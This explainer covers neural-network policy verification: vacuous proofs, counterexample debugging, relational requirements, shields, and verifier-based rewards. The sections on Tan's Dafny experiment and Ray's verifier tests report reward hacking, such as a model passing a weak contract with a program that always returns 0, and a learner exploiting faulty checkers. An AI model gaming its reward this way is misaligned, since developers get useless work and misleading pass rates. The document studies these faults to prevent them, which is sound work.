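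Few people would make that mistake knowingly, but mismatched units can have the same effect. A video player might divide download times by 100 before passing them to its network, so that they lie between 0 and 1. If the environment model uses this range but the requirement applies to "download times above 4", no input meets both conditions.

Certificates can also be vacuous. The third condition applies only to states with V(x) ≤ β. If β is 1 and α is 1.00001, as in the docking proof, a certificate that assigns 2 to every state meets the second and third conditions for any controller. Only the first condition rules it out, by requiring starting states to have values of 1 or less. Mandal and colleagues warn that training can drift towards this kind of certificate if the data contains too few starting states. Verification would detect the problem unless the specification also defined the starting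 states by conditions that no state can meet. All three conditions would then hold for any controller, so the proof would guarantee nothing.

To test whether a proof about a single decision is vacuous, the user can drop the condition on the output and ask the solver for any input that satisfies the condition on the input. If the solver returns UNSAT, the proof is vacuous. For a requirement on runs, the user can ask for a run in which the triggering situation occurs. Verifying a deliberately bad policy, such as a docking controller that never fires its thrusters, also helps. If that policy passes too, the requirement or the model is wrong.

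A proof can pass these tests and still show little about how well a policy works. For example, a video player can meet Pensieve's slow-network requirement by always picking the lowest resolution. The docking requirement avoids this weakness because the craft must both dock and obey a speed limit, which rules out staying still as well as rushing to the target.

### When a proof carries weight

A proof establishes little about hazards that its requirement leaves out. The docking proof, for example, covers a craft that moves in two dimensions and has no orientation. It doesn't show that the craft arrives facing the right way, stays in place afterwards or has enough fuel.

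The proof also does not show that the craft arrives in a reasonable time. The bound on the number of steps is (β − m)/ε, where β = 1, ε = 0.0000001 and m is the lowest value of V. If m is −10, the value the researchers assigned to the goal, a single controller could take up to 110 million steps, or about three and a half years at one second per step. Simulated runs usually took less than a minute at that rate, so this is a weakness of the guarantee rather than of the controller. An operator who needs a deadline would have to state it as a requirement and prove that the controller meets it.

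But a proof is worth more than the claim suggests when its requirement describes the harm itself. For example, approaching another spacecraft too fast is dangerous whatever else the controller does well. The physics of a short approach is well understood, and engineers can measure how far the real thrusters and sensors depart from the model. If they include those differences in the model and still obtain a proof, they have ruled out a serious accident over the entire range of starting states, which no number of simulated runs can do.

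Congestion control is a harder case, because a model that allows everything the Internet might do can make a useful requirement impossible to prove. Adding assumptions can make the proof succeed, as with Pensieve's download times, but the remaining doubt is whether those assumptions hold. The proof is still useful, because an assumption such as "each download takes 4 to 15 seconds" is easier to check against real traffic than the behaviour of a neural network.

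In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues note that most methods assume the environment's behaviour is known or accurately approximated, whereas real systems face disturbances and change over time. They write that methods based on certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden", since a learned certificate is another network that someone has to verify. Methods that track all reachable states become less precise as runs get longer, and worst-case methods either miss or greatly exaggerate rare failures that build up over long runs. For teams of agents, it is still unclear when verifying each agent separately guarantees that the whole team is safe.

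## How should developers use verification results?

A counterexample shows a developer an input and a wrong decision, but not the reason for the decision. Each possible cause needs a different repair, and a repair aimed at the wrong cause can remove the counterexample without fixing the fault. Developers should therefore diagnose the cause before attempting a repair, starting with the checks that can make the others unnecessary.

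### A debugging order

In an invented example, a learned policy drives a warehouse cart and decides twice a second whether to keep its speed or brake. It observes the cart's speed, the weight of the load and the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. The cart is required to brake if it is moving faster than 1 metre per second and an obstacle is within 2 metres. The policy completes 99 per cent of its test deliveries, but the verifier finds a violation. At 1.2 metres per second, with a 400 kg load and an obstacle 1.8 metres away, the cart keeps its speed.

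The developer starts by replaying the counterexample on the real cart, with a foam block as the obstacle. If the cart brakes, the verifier worked with a different network or a wrong environment model, and the developer should correct that and verify again before doing anything else. In this example the cart hits the block in all ten trials. (A long run of decisions may be hard to reproduce on hardware, in which case a good simulator has to do.)

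The next step is to check the requirement. A cart moving at speed v and decelerating at a constant rate a stops after v²/(2a) metres. With a full load, a is 0.5 m/s², so this cart needs 1.2²/(2 × 0.5) = 1.44 metres. If it waits half a second for its next decision, it travels another 0.6 metres before braking, for a total of 2.04 metres, and hits the obstacle. It is therefore right to require braking here, but the requirement is too strict for an empty cart, which brakes twice as hard and needs only 0.72 + 0.6 = 1.32 metres even if it waits.

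Then the developer compares what the two actions earn under the training reward. Suppose a delivery earns 10, each stop costs 1, and a collision costs 20 and ends the run. Some obstacles are people who step aside in time. If q is the probability that the obstacle stays where it is, the expected returns, ignoring discounting, are:

- keeping speed: 10(1 − q) − 20q = 10 − 30q
- braking: 10 − 1 = 9

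Keeping speed earns more reward than braking only if fewer than 1 in 30 obstacles stay put. In the training simulator a quarter of them do, so braking earns 9 and keeping speed earns only 2.5.

For a more complicated task, the developer would estimate these numbers from simulated runs that start with one action or the other. If braking scored worse, the policy might just be bad at restarting after a stop, so the developer should also try a sensible hand-written continuation before concluding that the reward is wrong.

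The reward favours braking, so the developer next checks how often training visited such states. The training records contain 2 million decisions. In 40,000 of them, the cart was moving fast enough and close enough to an obstacle for the requirement to apply, but it carried more than 350 kg in only 12 of those. A lightly loaded cart could safely brake one decision later, and the policy learned to brake that late with every load. This is a coverage gap, so the developer should add heavy loads to the training runs. Until the new policy is ready, a simple override can brake the cart whenever its stopping distance gets too close to the distance to the obstacle.

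| Finding | What to change |
|---|---|
| The violation disappears on replay | The environment model, or the copy of the network that the verifier checks |
| Experts accept the behaviour | The requirement |
| The violating action earns more, even with a good continuation | The reward |
| The compliant action earns more, and training contained few similar states | The training situations |
| The compliant action earns more, and training contained many similar states | The length of training, the learning algorithm or the network design |

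An override can serve as a temporary fix in the last three cases. After any repair, the new policy has to pass all the requirements again.

### What a reward patch can hide

Suppose the team skips the diagnosis and raises the collision penalty from 20 to 200. After retraining, the cart brakes 3 metres from every obstacle, whatever its load. It now meets the specification whenever an obstacle is within 2 metres, so the verifier returns UNSAT and the team considers the problem solved.

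But the policy still ignores the load. At the cart's top speed of 2 metres per second, a fully loaded cart needs 2²/(2 × 0.5) = 4 metres to stop. It starts braking at 3 metres and hits the obstacle at 1 metre per second. The requirement doesn't cover this situation because it applies only to obstacles within 2 metres. The original counterexample was the only sign that the policy mishandled heavy loads, and the larger penalty removed it. The larger penalty also made every empty cart stop earlier than necessary.

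The patch also makes a later diagnosis harder, because developers can't tell from a pass after retraining which fault the larger penalty corrected. Teams should therefore keep the old network and reward, along with the training records, so they can still compare the two actions under the reward that produced the violation.

### Requirements that compare two decisions

The cart's requirement names the correct action, and for many states nobody knows what that is. People train a policy partly because they can't write down the best decision for each situation. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, avoid the problem by comparing two decisions of the same policy π. Their requirements have the form:

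f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d, for every state x in a chosen range and every allowed change s

For a video player, s might raise the measured network speed slightly and leave the other inputs alone. The function f then measures how many levels the bitrate falls, and d is the largest acceptable fall. This requirement, which the researchers call monotonicity, is only that a slightly faster network should not lead to a much lower bitrate. It doesn't specify which bitrate is right. The researchers also check robustness: small changes to any of the inputs must not change the action much.

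To check such a requirement, the diffRL tool joins two copies of the network, as bounded model checking does, but the copies represent two versions of the same moment instead of two successive moments. The tool then runs one query for each forbidden pair of actions. Pensieve has six bitrates, so six pairs involve a drop of three or more levels, such as from the highest to the lowest. If all six queries return UNSAT, the requirement holds throughout the range.

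Zangooei and colleagues applied this method to Pensieve, Aurora and CMARS, which assigns radio capacity to groups of users in a mobile network. The most striking counterexample came from CMARS. In a lightly loaded network, it assigned 3 units of capacity, but it assigned 29 when the inputs changed by at most a thousandth of their range. CMARS is supposed to use as little capacity as it can while meeting its service agreements, so assigning 29 units for so little traffic is probably a mistake.

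A counterexample of this kind also helps with diagnosis because it gives the developer two actions for practically the same situation, and both can be scored under the training reward, as with the cart. Zangooei and colleagues suspect that CMARS violated its monotonicity requirements in situations that appeared too rarely in training, which would be a coverage gap.

Aurora was checked against three requirements. Two were that a slight improvement in conditions, in delivered packets for one and delay for the other, must never turn a clear increase in the sending rate into a clear decrease. The third was a robustness requirement. All three solvers proved every requirement when each of the nine inputs stayed within the middle 70 per cent of its range. Over the full ranges, one solver found violations of all three requirements, and the other two ran out of time.

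The proofs cover less than the 70 per cent figure suggests. Limiting each of nine inputs to 70 per cent of its range leaves 0.7⁹, or about 4 per cent, of the possible combinations. The excluded ends of the ranges probably include the situations that matter most, such as a link with no losses.

Relational requirements can also produce spurious counterexamples. For Pensieve, the researchers raise the measured speed and hold the download times fixed, although chunk size links the two. The solver can also choose a starting state that breaks this link. Replaying the counterexample is therefore still the first step. If the counterexample is unrealistic, the researchers suggest narrowing the allowed inputs.

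Developers also have to choose the direction, the tolerance and the size of the change, and they can get any of these wrong. A policy that always takes the same action passes every such check, so a pass is informative only if the policy also performs its task well.

### Acceptance tests during training

A developer who uses the requirements as an acceptance test, as Eliyahu and colleagues suggest, should check every requirement on each saved version. Zangooei and colleagues checked versions of Pensieve 10,000 training steps apart, starting with the untrained network. In the larger of their two Pensieve networks, later versions violated the network-speed requirement less often than early ones. But a few violations remained at the end, and some queries that the solvers had proved safe became unsafe after further training. If training continues after a pass, the developer therefore has to verify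 the new network or deploy the earlier one.

Timeouts belong in a separate category because an unanswered query is neither a pass nor a violation. They can also distort the choice between policy versions. Zangooei and colleagues observed that later versions can be harder to verify even when they behave better, because training produces more complicated decision boundaries. A developer who keeps the version with the most proofs might therefore pick an early, crude policy. Recording the return and, where possible, the violation rate next to each verdict guards against this.

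Network size also affects the number of timeouts. Two versions of Pensieve, one with layers of 128 neurons and one with layers of 64, earned nearly the same reward throughout training, but the smaller one had about 45 per cent fewer unanswered queries. Using several solvers also reduces the number of unanswered queries. Two solvers could handle the larger network, and about 60 per cent of the queries answered for it were answered by only one of them.

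Each query had a limit of ten minutes, so six queries take at most an hour per solver for each saved version. Some of this work is repetitive. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) extended Marabou to store combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that it has already ruled out. When the next query narrows the range of inputs or outputs, those combinations are still impossible, so Marabou can skip them. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. The stored combinations are valid only while the network stays the same, so they can speed up a binary search on one version of a policy but can't be reused for the next version.

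### Switching on a shield where the proof fails

Sometimes no available policy passes verification. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 policies on each of two navigation tasks and picked the five best for each. In the simpler task, Particle World, none of the five collided in 100 trials, yet the verifier found unsafe inputs for every one. A separate measurement put their collision rates between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent, too low to show up reliably in 100 trials.

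Developers can make such a policy usable by adding a shield, a separate program that checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. In Particle World, the shield prevented all collisions and changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions, but it had to check every one, so a run required 31 to 40 times as much computing time.

Corsi and colleagues reduced this overhead by using verification to decide where the shield is needed. A fast sampling tool first divides the possible inputs into regions that seem safe and regions that contain violations. Marabou then tries to prove the requirement for each region that seems safe, and any region where it finds a violation counts as unsafe. This left about 60,000 unsafe regions in Particle World, too many to search at every step, so the method merges them into fewer, larger ones. The shield runs only when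 the current state lies in a merged region. These regions may include some safe states, where running the shield wastes a little time but doesn't reduce safety.

| Task (five policies each) | Computing time with the shield always on | Share of steps with the selective shield on | Computing time with the selective shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31–40 times | 29–45% | 13–22 times |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4–4.8 times | 1–62% | 1.5–3.6 times |

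The times are multiples of the policy's computing time without a shield. They depend on the number of rules in the shield, and the researchers used 1,000, so the relative saving of 21 to 71 per cent is more informative.

The proofs took about two hours per policy in Particle World. For Mapless Navigation, the researchers skipped the proofs to save time and relied on the sampling tool alone. The guarantee for Mapless Navigation is therefore only probabilistic, and a region where its shield stays off may contain a violation.

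A shield enforces only the written requirement, and it needs a correct model of how actions affect the environment. Its replacement action is safe by that requirement but may be a poor choice for the task. A shield can also hide the fault, as a reward patch can, because collisions stop while the policy stays the same. Developers should therefore log every intervention. If the cart's override had to brake on a third of heavy deliveries, the policy would need more training, even if the cart never hit anything.

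In their survey, Marzari and colleagues also recommend using maps of unsafe regions to direct additional training to those regions and to estimate the remaining risk.

### When the verdict becomes the reward

A verifier that can recognise correct behaviour can also supply the reward for training, and developers already use verifiers this way with language models that write programs. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code in Dafny, a programming language in which each function can carry a contract. The contract states what the function may assume about its inputs and what must be true of its result. Dafny's verifier tries to prove that the model's code meets the contract, but it does not check the model itself.

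The model received 618 programming tasks, each with an English description and a contract. It earned a reward of 1 for a program that passed verification, 0.1 for one that only compiled, and 0 otherwise. It also earned 0 if it changed the contract or used a command that switches verification off. On 265 held-out validation tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

The average reward of 0.581 can overstate the share of programs that passed verification, because a program that only compiles still receives 0.1. If v is the verified share and all the other programs compiled, the average reward is v + 0.1(1 − v), which equals 0.581 at v = 0.534. If none of the others compiled, v is 0.581. So between 53 and 58 per cent of the programs passed verification.

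Tan then read the model's answers to five of the validation tasks and found that some programs had passed without doing the intended task. In a task about packing cowbells, the contract required only that the result be at least 0, so the model wrote a program that always returns 0. In another task, about the area of a farm, the contract contained a helper function that calculated the answer, and the model's program called it.

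The cowbell program is the more serious case because it is useless, even though the proof that it meets its contract is valid. The farm program is a poor exercise for the model, but it still gives the right answer. Five tasks are too few to estimate how often either problem occurs.

The cowbell task is a clear reward fault, since a program that is optimal for the written reward fails at the intended task. It began as a requirement fault because the contract was too weak. A gap in a requirement lets some bad behaviour through even if a team only uses the requirement to check a finished policy. If the requirement is also the reward, training pushes the policy towards that gap, and the verifier can't expose the resulting behaviour because it satisfies the requirement. The safeguards against changing the contract didn't help because the model didn't change it.

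To repair the tasks, Tan had another language model rate each one for difficulty, how faithfully its contract matched the description, and how much of the solution it gave away. Tan applied this filter to a wider collection of 2,334 tasks and kept 1,149. Training on them was much harder. The reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end.

Harder tasks slow down learning because the training method compares several answers to the same task and learns nothing if all of them fail. If each answer succeeds with probability p, a group of K answers contains both successes and failures with probability:

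1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each of eight answers independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 per cent at p = 0.5 but only about 8 per cent at p = 0.01. Removing weak contracts made the reward more accurate, but it also removed many tasks the model could succeed on.

In a further experiment, a model with 30 billion parameters could read the verifier's error messages and try up to four times. The share of held-out tasks it solved rose from 5.4 to 31.1 per cent. (The thesis's summary gives the starting figure as 9.7 per cent, but 9.7 is the smaller model's average reward on a single attempt.) The model hardly learned to use the error messages. In the validation records, 87 of its 90 verified programs passed at the first attempt, and the other 3 came from the 233 cases in which the first attempt failed.

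The filter depends on another model's judgement of each contract. Before training starts, developers could also quickly test every contract on a few deliberately useless programs, such as one that always returns 0. Any contract that accepts one needs more work. This test would have caught the cowbell task, and it works like verifying a deliberately bad policy to see whether a requirement excludes anything.

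### Testing the verifier before training

The verifier can also be wrong even when the requirement is correct. Dafny's verifier is a mature tool, but many rewards for language models come from short scripts that compare an answer with the correct one or run a few tests. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) proposes testing these scripts before training by giving them many wrong answers and counting how many they accept.

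Ray wrote a faulty version and a strict version of each of three such verifiers. They check answers to arithmetic problems, tool calls (commands that a model sends to other software), and short programs. The faults imitate common mistakes. For example, the faulty arithmetic verifier accepts an answer if the first number in the text is correct.

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted by the faulty version | Wrong answers accepted by the strict version | Most effective repairs |
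|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83% | 0% | Require a clearly marked final answer |
| Tool calls | 87% | 0% | Check the values in the command as well as its format |
| Programs | 56% | 0% | Ignore printed text and add hidden tests |

These rates don't show how common such faults are, because Ray inserted the faults on purpose and designed the wrong answers to trigger them. The zero rates for the strict versions apply only to the same generated answers.

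A second experiment tested whether a learner would exploit the faults. A simple learning algorithm chose among fixed answer templates and received a verifier's verdict as its reward. With the faulty arithmetic verifier, its average reward reached 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 17 per cent of its answers. With the strict verifier, its average reward was 0.91 and 91 per cent of its answers were accepted. The experiment didn't include a language model, so it doesn't show how quickly a language model would find the same faults.

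Ray also tested existing tools. One, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All 10 mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer, so whether accepting them is an error depends on what the developer wants to accept. Another tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 faulty commands, but it could not read any of them. Like a vacuous proof, that result is no evidence of how the tool would treat a faulty command it could read. Developers should therefore report a verifier's false acceptance rate together with how many answers it could process and how many correct ones it rejected.

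### Keeping some requirements out of training

Even a well-tested reward can have gaps that nobody thought of. A developer can look for them by keeping some requirements out of training and checking them only at the end, as researchers do with test data. Ray's experiment with the two arithmetic verifiers recorded the strict verifier's verdicts but kept them out of training, which revealed the difference between 97 and 17 per cent.

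A held-out requirement should serve the same purpose as the training requirements but cover different situations. For the cart, the team could train with the rule about obstacles within 2 metres and hold out a rule that a fully loaded cart at top speed must brake at 4.5 metres. The policy with the raised collision penalty would pass the training rule but fail the held-out one. Another held-out rule could require the cart to keep moving when the way is clear, which would detect a policy that passes both braking rules by braking all the time.

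A held-out check becomes less independent the more developers use it. Suppose a faulty policy has a 10 per cent chance of passing the check by luck. If the team tries 20 such policies and keeps any that passes, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The check also loses independence if developers study each held-out failure and adjust the training until it disappears. They then need a new requirement for the final check.

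If developers withhold a requirement about a serious hazard from training, the policy may not learn to avoid that hazard. A reasonable compromise is to include the hazard in the training situations and the reward, and hold out only a particular formal statement of it. The final policy must still satisfy every requirement, including the held-out ones.

### How far the methods reach

The networks in the 2026 study of relational requirements are no larger than the controllers that Eliyahu and colleagues listed in 2021, which had between 20 and somewhat more than a thousand neurons. The bigger Pensieve network has 896 ReLUs, so a query with two copies of it has 1,792. The solvers already left many queries unanswered when the inputs covered their full ranges, and these queries concerned a single moment rather than a run of decisions.

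The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. Queries over a narrow range of inputs are much easier, and two versions of the same network from different stages of training can differ greatly in difficulty. The comparison of solvers by Marzari and colleagues also uses small tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft.

Agents built on large language models are far outside this range. The 7-billion-parameter model in the Dafny experiment has about 68,000 times as many parameters as the larger Pensieve network. In 2024, Corsi and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to verify large language models at all. The methods for small policies assume a fixed list of inputs, but large language models work with histories of varying length, which Marzari and colleagues still list as an unsolved problem in 2026.

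The requirement would still be hard to write even with faster solvers. "An obstacle is within 2 metres" is a condition on one number, but no range of numbers captures "the user has not agreed to this purchase" in every possible wording. The environment model would also have to cover whatever websites, programs and people might do in response. So these agents currently have no equivalent of a proof over all inputs, a map of all unsafe regions, or a shield that switches off wherever the policy is proved safe.

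A developer can apply the debugging order to a failure found by ordinary testing, without a proof. Comparing returns under the training reward, testing a reward script before training, and holding out some checks don't require a proof either. Relational requirements can still guide tests, for example by giving an agent the same request in two wordings, but testing a sample of such pairs can't rule out violations in other pairs. Formal proof is still possible for some language model outputs. If a model writes a Dafny program, the difficulty of verifying it depends on the program and its contract, not on the model's size.
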